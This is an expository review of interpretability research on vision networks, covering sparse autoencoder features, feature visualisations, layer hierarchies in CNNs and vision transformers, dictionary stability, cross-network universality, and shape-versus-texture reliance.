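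In a transformer, a feature may be most active on a patch that didn't cause the activation, because attention can move information between patches. Rating the labels doesn't solve this problem. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained sparse autoencoders on a CLIP transformer and traced each feature's activation back to the patches that caused it. A feature they call "despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the cause was a frowning face and spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Anyone labelling the feature from its most active patch would have called it a floor detector.

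The researchers pasted patches onto a blank image one by one, and the patches they had traced restored the activation faster than the most active patches did. They inspected 100 features per layer and judged that such displaced features were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% at layer 22. An IoU computed from active pixels would be misleading for these features, even with perfect pixel labels.

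### What people learn from feature visualisations

Ordinary photographs that strongly activate a unit can help people predict its behaviour better than feature visualisations do, even though visualisations should be better evidence of what causes the unit to activate. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues showed participants reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with feature visualisations, where guessing gives 50%.

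If people guess whenever they don't know, the 82% score for visualisations means that they knew the answer in 64% of trials, and the 92% score for photographs means that they knew it in 84%. Visualisations are therefore informative, but less so than photographs, the simplest alternative. With a single reference image, the scores fell to 65% for visualisations and 73% for photographs. Photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. The task measures how well people predict responses to photographs, and a visualisation might still be more useful for working out which part of a photograph matters, as with the dog-like fur of unit 143 in mixed4a.

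Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used the same kind of task in 2023 to test whether larger and more accurate networks are easier to interpret. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Units were no easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. None of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1, and some did worse. InceptionV1, the most thoroughly catalogued network, may therefore be unusually easy to catalogue, and its high share of interpretable units is a poor guide to other networks.

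A high score on this task shows only that people have a rough idea of what a unit detects. Someone who believes that a pet detector responds to all animals will still usually choose a picture of a dog over one of a teapot. Oikarinen and colleagues class Zimmermann's measure as close to AUC, the chance that a strongly activating image fits an explanation better than a weakly activating one, and AUC is among the scores that failed their tests. This weakness does little to undermine the comparison between networks, because all nine were tested with the same task.

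In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about feature visualisations by building networks whose visualisations show any pattern the designer wants, while the units respond to photographs as before. This is possible because optimised images look very different from photographs, so a network can process the two along separate paths. Someone could use this method to make a network look harmless to an inspector.

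A rigged network shows only what is possible, but the team also found that ordinary networks process feature visualisations very differently from photographs. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the network, visualisations can be reliable only for a very restricted set of functions. Other evidence can provide that knowledge. Olah's team already treated the pictures in its catalogue more like variable names in a program than full descriptions. The curve detectors would keep their label without visualisations, because photographs, drawn curves and the weights all support it. The objection is serious for the many units in later layers whose labels rest only on visualisations and a few of the photographs that activate them most.

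## Features across the layers of vision transformers

Attention gives every patch in a vision transformer access to the whole image from the first layer. If features for colours and edges still appear in earlier layers than features for objects, small receptive fields can't be the reason.

Even with access to the whole image, the first attention step can only use simple transformations of raw pixels. It averages these, and one small MLP then processes the result. Detecting a dog's head from its eyes, fur and snout probably takes several such rounds. Transformers are therefore a good test of whether the hierarchy comes from small receptive fields, but they can't rule out that complex features need more steps.

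### How transformer layers differ from convolutional ones

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) published the first detailed comparison in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* They studied four transformers and two ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images. For each attention head, they measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on. Some heads in the lowest layers drew on nearby patches and others on patches across the image, as all heads did in the highest layers.

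Whether local heads formed depended on the amount of training data. When the team trained large transformers on ImageNet alone, the lower layers didn't learn to attend locally, and the networks performed much worse. This suggests that local information is useful in the early layers even when the architecture doesn't require it, but it doesn't prove it, because a shortage of data harms a large network in other ways too.

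Raghu and colleagues also compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method measures how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of images, then how closely those similarities match between two layers. The ResNets had distinct stages, with little similarity between low and high layers. The transformers' layers were much more alike from bottom to top. The lower half of a ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer.

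Much of that uniformity comes from the way transformers are built, and it can coexist with a hierarchy of features. Each attention or MLP step adds its result to a patch's vector through a skip connection. Suppose each step adds an update one third as long as the vector and at right angles to it. The vector's cosine similarity with its original value is then 0.95 after one step and still 0.53 after twelve. New features can therefore arrive at every step while most of the old content remains. When the team trained transformers without skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it.

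CKA measures how similar two layers are overall, but it doesn't identify the features they share. Researchers had to label the features in each layer to find the shared ones.

### From colours to objects

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled 768 units in each of the 12 layers of four transformers with the same architecture. One learned from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with human labels. CLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, learned from 142 million unlabelled images. The fourth was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The team used CLIP-Dissect to choose a word for each unit from a list of 20,000, then sorted the words into categories. They did the same for a ResNet-50.

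All four transformers followed the same broad order. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different words also rose, from fewer than 100 in the early layers to around twice as many in the late ones. The ResNet-50 showed a similar progression, with more emphasis on textures in its middle layers.

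The features varied with the type of training. Textures accounted for almost half of the labelled units in the MAE's middle layers, and simple textures still strongly activated some units in its last layer. This makes sense for a network that has to restore missing pixels. In CLIP, about a quarter of the labelled units in the late layers were labelled with activities, such as golf or cooking, which captions often mention.

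The team also checked the order without using words. They took the five images that most activated each unit and scored their complexity with another network trained on human ratings. Average complexity rose through the layers in three of the transformers. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle, fell slightly and rose again in the last layer.

These results cover fewer than half of the units. CLIP-Dissect scores how well each label fits, and the team kept only the units that scored above their layer's average, around 310 to 330 of the 768. Because each layer has its own threshold, the method can't show whether some layers are easier to label than others. The discarded units might respond to several things, or to something with no common English word. A fixed threshold would have found more concepts in DINOv2, but the team reports that it didn't change the order of the categories.

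The increase in distinct concepts is less convincing than the shift from colours to objects, because the team's final list of 1,450 words had only 45 for colours and 74 for textures or materials, compared with 449 for objects and machines. In the first layer of the transformer trained with labels, 19 units were called "green". These units may be near-copies, or they may respond to different shades or to green in different places, which a single word can't distinguish.

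The categories also don't include edges, lines or curves. CLIP-Dissect uses a unit's average activation over an image, which works well for a colour that fills the picture but poorly for a corner in one patch. The labels may therefore overstate the share of first-layer units that detect colours.

Another reason to look beyond single units is that the 768 units here are the numbers each MLP adds to the residual stream, where features need not line up with them.

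### Corners and curves in the early layers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* avoids this problem by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The researchers trained them on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained with labels, and labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features in every layer easier to interpret than single units.

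The researchers looked at the patch that activated a feature most as well as the whole image, and found that early-layer features that had seemed meaningless detect small patterns. One first-layer feature responds to an L-shaped corner that lines up with the grid of patches, but not to the same corner split between patches. This is strong evidence that the feature works within a single patch, although attention could have given it access to the neighbouring ones.

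Curve detectors appear soon afterwards and together cover every angle. The researchers traced one of them back through the network and found that colour contrasts feed a line detector, which feeds a simple curve detector, which helps to build a more complex one. InceptionV1 builds its curves in much the same order. Since the transformer isn't limited to small receptive fields, the resemblance suggests that lines are simply a good starting point for building curves.

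Features in later layers are less tied to a particular appearance. One responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features up to layer 5 (counting from 0) responded to green. A feature for round shapes followed in layer 6, one for round fruit in layer 8 and one for Granny Smiths in layer 9.

That sequence covers only one photograph and the top three features in each layer, so an ablation gives better evidence that the network uses such features. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, and a graffiti feature contributed to the answer "freight car". When the researchers removed misleading features like this one for seven categories, the network's score for telling the real object from the misleading cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

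### Dictionaries too large to read

Most SAE catalogues are far too large to label by hand. *A suite of vision sparse autoencoders* describes eight dictionaries for different layers of a CLIP transformer, with 65,536 features each. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2, with 491,520 features in total.

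Olson's team used ImageNet's hierarchy of categories to search these features automatically for ones that respond to every category in a larger group and to nothing outside it. At layer 24, most features responded either to one category or to many unrelated ones. Layer 36 had 90 features that exactly matched a larger group, such as woodwind instruments, warships or whales. Some of these matches are less impressive because the group is small. ImageNet has only two categories of whale, for example.

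Olson and colleagues found little feature activity in the early layers, but they studied the class token, an extra list of numbers that belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final answer. Raghu's team had found that skip connections carry the class token through the first half of a transformer with relatively little change, while the patches change more. A catalogue of the class token's features will therefore miss much of what the early layers compute.

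### Features with no everyday name

The middle layers are the hardest to label. The annotators of the 6,600 features found some in these layers that respond to the narrow space between two objects, or to the vanishing point where lines of perspective meet. People can describe these features once they notice them, but a list of common nouns wouldn't help label them. Middle layers may also be harder to break down into a few features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), an average of 552 features out of 6,144 were active at once in layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 76 out of 3,072 in layer 11. The two dictionaries differ in size, so the layers themselves may explain only part of the gap.

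Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 features from the output of DINOv2's final layer. They then calculated which features mattered most for classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth.

For many ImageNet categories, one of the most important features was active everywhere except on the object. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" features. One is active on the patches around a rabbit, and anyone who saw only those patches would label the feature "grass" or "background". But the activation disappeared when the researchers covered the rabbit, so the feature means something like "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here".

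The 50 most important features for outlining objects all responded along boundaries. The features for depth fell into three main groups, which the researchers identified by blurring or filtering the images in different ways. One group responded to perspective lines, another to shadows and soft changes in light, and the third to abrupt changes between fine and coarse texture. This last group resembles the high-low frequency detectors that InceptionV1 develops in mixed3a.

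Simple features generally appear first in a vision transformer, but skip connections can carry them through the later layers, so features that InceptionV1 computes early on can still be present at a transformer's output. A linear readout can recover a patch's exact place in the grid up to about layer 8, but after that mainly its rough horizontal and vertical position remains.

DINOv2 also has registers, which are extra tokens like the class token. Hundreds of features were active only on the registers, compared with one that was active only on the class token. The register features the team inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion.

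Fel and colleagues doubt that a list of separate directions is the right description of these features. They suggest that each patch's representation is a sum of several mixtures, so a patch might be mostly "rabbit" among animals and mostly "brown" among colours. Attention produces something similar, because each head outputs a weighted average and the network then adds the heads together. They consider their evidence compatible with this idea but not proof of it. In the block-sparse dictionary of DINOv3, concepts typically used two to four dimensions, which also suggests that single directions are too simple.

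### Whether two dictionaries agree

A catalogue is less useful if training the dictionary again produces different entries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained dictionaries four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They paired the entries of two dictionaries in the best possible way and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\cdot D'_{\pi(i)}$$

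Here *D*ᵢ and *D*′ᵢ are directions of length one in the two dictionaries, and π is a way of pairing them. Identical dictionaries score 1. On DINOv2, standard Top-K SAEs scored 0.54.

The average similarity alone can't establish the team's rough interpretation that half of the features return and the other half are new. Four pairs with similarities of 1, 1, 0.08 and 0.08 average 0.54, and half of that catalogue would be reliable. Four pairs at 0.54 each have the same average, but none of that catalogue would be reliable. Anyone making a catalogue would need the similarity for each feature in order to publish only the ones that return.

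To make the dictionary more stable, the team required every direction to be close to a mixture of real activations. They grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters and built the dictionary from the cluster centres, allowing small deviations. Stability rose to 0.93, and the dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as before. The 32,000 features in *Into the Rabbit Hull* come from a dictionary of this type.

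Stability doesn't guarantee that the features are right, because a method can produce the same wrong features every time. In the published pseudocode, training also starts from the cluster centres, so some of the agreement may come from a shared starting point. A second test is more reassuring. The researchers made images that each contained four of 20 possible objects, and checked whether the dictionary had a separate feature for each object. The constrained dictionaries detected the objects with 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for Top-K SAEs. The SAE score is only slightly above the 80% that would come from marking every object as absent.

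The constrained dictionaries also contain some very specific features. One responds to barbers but not to their customers, and another responds to the shadows of dogs.

Agreement between dictionaries may also vary with depth. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 49,152 features on each layer of a CLIP transformer while it processed random noise. Dictionaries with different starting points and settings shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deep layers. Agreement was lowest in the middle layers, where people also find features hardest to name. These percentages may not apply to dictionaries trained on photographs, and some of the disagreement comes from the different settings.

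Many of the features from the noise experiment responded consistently to one kind of thing when Suresh and colleagues later tested them on photographs, although the dictionary's training had included no photographs. The network had activated those features, at least in part, in response to noise. Labels based on top images therefore call for caution, because a consistent set of top images doesn't show that a feature is active only when the subject of those images is present.

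### Which layers settle first

We can't infer the order in which a network learned its features from their order in the finished network. Zeiler and Fergus saw the lower layers of their convolutional network settle long before the upper ones, so it seemed natural that a network would learn edges first and then build on them.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tested this in a small 12-layer transformer. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and trained SAEs on its class token at many points along the way. To match features across layers and epochs, they recorded how strongly each feature responded to 50,000 images and looked for features that ranked the images similarly.

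They then calculated the feature's average layer at each epoch *t*:

$$m_t=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,e^{S_{\ell,t}}}{\sum_{\ell}e^{S_{\ell,t}}}$$

*S* is the similarity of the match at layer ℓ, and the sums include only layers with a reasonably strong match. If a feature first matches equally well at layers 5 and 7, its average layer is 6. If it later matches equally well at layers 3 and 5, the average is 4, and the feature has moved two layers towards the input.

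Features moved mostly early in training, and mostly towards earlier layers. Where movement was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. At any given layer and epoch, at most 4% of features moved more than one layer deeper. The deep layers also settled sooner and more firmly than the early ones, the opposite of what Zeiler and Fergus saw.

One possible explanation is that producing the final answer requires certain information. The class token first obtains that information in a late layer, and earlier layers learn to supply it as training continues. The features would then spread from later layers to earlier ones.

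This movement may simply be a product of the training recipe. Järve and colleagues used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a factor of 0.75. In its usual form, this gives each layer a learning rate 0.75 times that of the layer above, so the first layer's rate is 0.75¹¹, or about 4%, of the twelfth's. Early layers should then settle later, and features might appear to move towards the input as those layers caught up. A second run, on a smaller set of ImageNet images grouped into broader categories, showed broadly similar movement, but it used the same recipe, so it can't rule this out. Both runs were supervised, and the SAEs covered only the class token. If the patch tokens came to represent edges and colours in the first few epochs, this method could have missed it.

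The experiment does support one version of "learned from the bottom up", in that general features came before specific ones, even though the layers didn't settle from bottom to top. Of the features that the team traced from epoch 1, 8% responded mainly to a single ImageNet category, compared with 33% of those traced from epoch 300. Repeating the experiment on the patches, with the same learning rate in every layer, would show whether the deep layers settle first.

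## What the detectors share and where they differ

Researchers have tested some of these detectors much more thoroughly than others. In the table, "pictures" means feature visualisations or dataset examples, and a dash means no evidence of that kind.

| Detector | Level | Network | Pictures | Controlled stimuli | Weights | Ablation | Similar detectors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
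| Gabor filters | Low | InceptionV1 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Nearly all convolutional networks; simple cells in V1 |
| Black-and-white | Low | InceptionV1 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| High-low frequency | Mid | InceptionV1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | AlexNet, VGG19, ResNets; related cells in mouse V1 |
| Curves | Mid | InceptionV1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | AlexNet, VGG19, ResNets, transformers; related cells in monkey V4 |
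| Small eyes | High | InceptionV1 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Dog heads | High | InceptionV1 | Yes | – | Yes | – | AlexNet |
| Cars | High | InceptionV1 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Faces | High | AlexNet | Yes | Live webcam | – | – | A network trained on video; macaque face cells |
| Spiders and Spider-Man | High | CLIP | Yes | Written words | – | – | Human cells for particular people |
| Beds | High | AlexNet trained on scenes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
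| Snow, mountains, houses, trees | High | VGG-16 trained on scenes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Tree units in an image generator |
| Graffiti | High | Vision transformer | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |

No detector has all four kinds of evidence. The curve and high-low frequency detectors lack only evidence from ablation. Ablation shows that the networks use the bed and snow units, but nobody has traced the weights that build them. If different networks learned the same features, researchers could combine these results, and a mechanism found in InceptionV1 would probably hold for VGG-16 too.

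### Whether different networks learn the same features

Olah and colleagues use the term "universality" for the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. In 2020 they showed curve and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, but described their evidence as anecdotal. A proper test would establish what several features detect, show that the same features form in many networks, and then show that the same weights connect them. They wrote that if universality is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important networks and hope that these don't change every year.

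Most comparisons between networks use the weaker test of whether two units are active on the same images. Olah and colleagues point out that a fur detector and a dog-body detector could pass this test. Suppose 80 of 1,000 image patches show a dog's body and another 20 show a fur rug. The dog-body detector outputs 1 on the 80 dog patches, the fur detector outputs 1 on all 100, and both output 0 elsewhere. Their outputs have a correlation of 0.88, although the two units detect different things.

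In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network much like AlexNet, each from different random weights. The copies' accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another. They also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of all the units in that layer of the other copy.

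| Layer | Units with no match above 0.5 | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% | 0.16 |
| conv2 | 37% | 0.34 |
| conv3 | 63% | 0.38 |
| conv4 | 92% | 0.42 |
| conv5 | 75% | 0.44 |

Two units with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance, yet most units in the last three layers have no match even at this low threshold. Curve and high-low frequency detectors come from early layers, where matches are common, so they are a poor guide to whether dog-head or car detectors recur.

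A unit can lack a match even when both networks represent the same feature. One copy might use six units for faces where another uses five, leaving at least one unit without a partner although both represent faces equally well. This seems to explain some of the mismatches in the first two layers, where a few units in one copy were usually enough to predict a unit in the other. With a penalty that favoured small groups, the average was 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. Predictions in later layers were poor, with errors not far below the 0.48 to 0.50 found when the heaviest penalty left few units to predict from. Li and colleagues didn't fully understand why. They also compared only units in the same layer, so they would have missed a feature that one copy computes a layer later than another.

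Amil Dravid and colleagues removed that restriction in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). They compared five networks that analyse images, including CLIP and a masked autoencoder, with three that generate them. A generator made 1,600 images, and they correlated each of its units with every unit in another network, across all images and positions. Two units matched if each was among the five units in its network most correlated with the other. They typically found around 50 concepts for each set of images. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, the concepts included the fish, the person's head and hand, outlines and shading.

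Fifty is a small number for networks with thousands of units, but a concept counted only if it appeared in every network compared. The researchers also warn that correlations can mislead. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, the matched "tongue" units in two networks were both active where the tongue would have been. The units may respond to the surrounding muzzle instead, so two networks can share a feature that people have mislabelled in both.

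### How the shared units change with size

A later study followed these matches into much larger networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared image generators with vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2, at sizes from about 80 million to 5 billion weights. They counted two units as a match only if each was the other's single closest. The number of matches *R* grew with the number of units *N* as

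$$R=cN^{\alpha}$$

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has four times as many matched units, so their share falls by 60%. The team gives exact counts for pairs of language models that differ only in their random start. In the smallest pair, 517 of 3,072 units matched (17%), and in the largest, 5,178 of 98,304 (5%).

The rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches may be weak, but chance doesn't explain them. When the researchers scrambled the order of one network's activations, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number didn't grow steadily.

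To explain the falling share, Dravid and colleagues treat units as a limited budget. They rank features by importance, *w*ᵣ ∝ *r*^(−β), and let *s*ᵣ measure how cleanly a single unit isolates feature *r*. The network then solves

$$\max_{s\ge 0}\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

Because of the logarithm, making a clean unit cleaner helps less and less. In the solution, the number of features with their own clean unit grows as *N*^(1/β), and β = 1.6 gives an exponent of 0.63, which is within the observed range. The less important features share units, and each network can mix them differently, which would explain why so many units have no partner.

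The model assumes the ranking of features, so the exponent is only a weak test of the model. The model also predicts that, as networks grow, the matched units become cleaner while the rest stay mixed. To test this, the team showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether they shared a single feature. In larger networks, the answer was "yes" more often for matched units and less often for the others. GPT-5.4's judgments are imperfect. In a separate check, it was 79% accurate at predicting which new images would activate a unit, compared with 50% for guessing.

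Unlike the others, DINOv3 doesn't show a steady rise in matched units with size. Its training includes an extra rule that keeps some internal activations similar to those from earlier in training, and the team suspects that this changes how the network organises its units. Universality may therefore depend on the training method as well as the images.

### Shared directions in networks and brains

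Two networks could also share a feature that neither stores in a single unit. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such features in the final layers of three transformers: DINOv2, a network called SigLIP that learned from captioned images, and one trained on ImageNet labels. They trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features for all three:

$$Z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big),\qquad \hat A^{(j)}=Z\,D^{(j)}$$

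Each training step converts one network's activations into a list of features, then uses that list to rebuild the activations of all three networks. A feature is therefore most useful if it helps rebuild all three sets of activations.

More than 1,000 of the features were active equally often in the three networks, and a second large group was active mainly in two of them. But a feature can be active equally often in each network without being active on the same patches. For the roughly 100 most important features, when one network activated the feature, all three did so 50 to 80% of the time. Across all the features, the figure was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the network trained on labels and 34% for SigLIP.

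Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, because importance rose with the number of times all three networks activated a feature together. Part of this correlation arises because they calculate importance from a feature's average activation, so a feature active on more patches tends to score higher on both measures.

Some features were active only in DINOv2. They responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle, and the corners of box-shaped objects. These features are consistent with the depth features that other researchers found in DINOv2, and they may result from training that rewards similar outputs for different crops of the same picture.

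Only 23% to 38% of the shared dictionary's features had a reasonably close counterpart in the dictionaries trained on each network separately. This low overlap is less surprising given that two ordinary dictionaries trained on the same DINOv2 activations also agree poorly. A fair comparison would need the overlap between two separate dictionaries for each of these networks.

The fur and dog-body problem also applies here, since a dictionary entry only has to help rebuild three sets of activations. Images generated from the same entry sometimes differed between networks. The images for "brown grass" included birds in some networks, and simple patterns such as curves were larger in DINOv2.

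In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with people. They used brain scans of eight volunteers, each due to see 10,000 photographs, and trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of six vision networks. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they found the feature whose activations across the photographs were most similar to the voxel's response.

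The best match had a similarity of 0.76, but the average over voxels was only 0.24. This similarity is roughly a correlation, so a typical voxel's best feature accounts for about 6% of the variation in its response. An average of 0.24 is still much better than chance, because with 9,000 photographs the best of several hundred thousand unrelated features would reach a similarity of only about 0.05. The unexplained 94% isn't a measure of how much brains and networks differ, because noise in the scans lowers the similarity and each voxel combines the activity of many cells.

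The matches followed the known map of the visual system. Features that best matched the brain's face area responded to faces, and the same was true for areas that respond to bodies, scenes, words and food. The networks and the brain therefore share broad dimensions, such as whether a photograph contains a face. To show that they share a particular detector, researchers need single-cell recordings, as in the work on curves in V4.

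### Whether complexity rises with depth

Labels for AlexNet's units and for several vision transformers shift from colours to objects in later layers, but late layers may still contain simple features. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 and measured how much computation each one needed.

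The ordinary measure of information from statistics would not work for this. Encrypting a photograph preserves all its information, but makes a dog in it much harder to find. The team therefore counted only the information that a simple linear readout could extract. For a feature *z*, they measured this information *I* at each of *n* layers:

$$K(z)=1-\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I\big(f_\ell(x)\to z\big)$$

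Here *f*_ℓ(*x*) is the output of layer ℓ for image *x*. In a four-layer network, a colour feature with readout scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1 has a complexity of 0.08, while a whisker feature with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 has a complexity of 0.70.

The simplest features included sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features linked to people and trademarks were of intermediate complexity. Ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers were among the most complex. The high ranking of curves is surprising because InceptionV1 detects them in an early layer. However, a feature labelled "curves" at the end of a ResNet may require more than a simple arc. People also chose the labels by looking at pictures, and each label applies to a group of features.

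Skip connections, which ResNets share with transformers, explain how simple features reach the end of the network:

$$f_{\ell+1}(x)=f_\ell(x)+g_\ell(f_\ell(x))$$

The team compared the copied part *f*_ℓ and the newly computed part *g*_ℓ with the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features. After about the third block, the copied part already carried nearly all the information about the simple features, while the complex features built up gradually in both parts. A colour feature in the last layer can therefore come from near the start of the network, passed along almost unchanged.

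This makes the layer where a feature is found a poor measure of its complexity. But the study can't independently confirm that complexity rises with depth, because it defines complex features as those that become readable late. Dorszewski and colleagues provide better evidence. They used a separate network, trained on human ratings, to score the complexity of images that activate transformer units, and the scores generally rose with depth. These scores didn't depend on when a feature becomes readable.

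Fel and colleagues also calculated how much each feature contributed to the network's answers. After one pass through the training data, important features could be simple or complex, but after 90 passes they were mostly simple. The network may still need complex features such as ears and whiskers, because many features that each contribute a little can matter a great deal together.

Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5. Meanwhile, the most important 1% of features became simpler, meaning they could be read in earlier layers. Features in a small vision transformer similarly moved towards the input, possibly because its early layers had lower learning rates. That explanation is less likely here, since Fel and colleagues describe only one learning-rate schedule for their whole network. They caution that the network may represent some features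 in a needlessly complicated way early in training, which makes the complexity measure less reliable.

### Shape or texture

If networks rely mostly on simple features, a supposed dog-head detector might respond to fur. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whole networks with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People usually classified the images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet usually classified them by texture.

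The same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a network that can't use overall shape. It scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores, so rearranging the patches doesn't change the result. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct label was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 89.9% for InceptionV1 using a single network and a single crop. Brendel and Bethge started from a newer design, so the comparison somewhat favors their network, but it shows that a network can classify most ImageNet images without using how an object's parts fit together.

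*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test with mixed images was unfair. The "texture" in those images also included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave a network more evidence for the texture's category. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

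Burgert's team instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine texture, converted images to grey, or cut them into tiles and shuffled the tiles. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the same images into 16 categories.

A plain ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture in the images. It kept 83% when they shuffled nine tiles, each about 75 pixels wide, but only 28% when they shuffled 36 tiles, each about 37 pixels wide. People kept 76% with the smaller tiles. The team concludes that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the form of a part, and not on texture.

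People and networks saw the same images, so the comparison between them is sound. The comparison between shape and texture is weaker because, by the team's measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling small tiles left only 18% of the shape. Accuracy might have fallen much further if smoothing had removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape. The team also chose most of the photographs from those another ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and such images may contain more cues than usual.

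Brendel and Bethge's network can do well with 33-pixel patches because it learned to use patches alone. An ordinary ResNet learns from whole photographs, so it can come to depend on patterns that cross the borders between 37-pixel tiles, and it fails when those tiles are shuffled. Shuffling also creates false edges. Brendel and Bethge's result shows that small patches contain enough information for most ImageNet labels, while Burgert's shows that an ordinary ResNet also uses information beyond them.

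Training makes a large difference. With a modern training recipe, a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the small shuffled tiles, and the newer ConvNeXt V2 kept 65%. Some other convolutional networks remained much more sensitive to the shuffling. Networks trained with captions came closest to people overall. Dorszewski and colleagues cite two studies in which vision transformers relied less on texture than convolutional networks did. The subject of the images matters too. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture.

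None of these experiments measured individual units. A network can contain a good dog-head detector and still base most of its answers on fur, and Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found shape information in deep layers which the classifier didn't consistently use. A texture bias in the final answer therefore doesn't prove that the label "dog head" is wrong. It does make the label less certain when the only evidence is dog photographs, because nearly all of them show fur as well as a head, which is why unit 143 of mixed4a looked like a dog-head detector.

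The claim that the dog-head units in InceptionV1 detect heads rather than fur has better support, because their weights depend on where the parts of the head are, which would be unnecessary for detecting fur. Burgert's method could test the units further if researchers recorded their activations instead of the network's final answer. Smoothing the fur in a photograph of a dog should stop a fur detector from responding but not a head detector, while shuffling the tiles should stop the head detector but not the fur detector.
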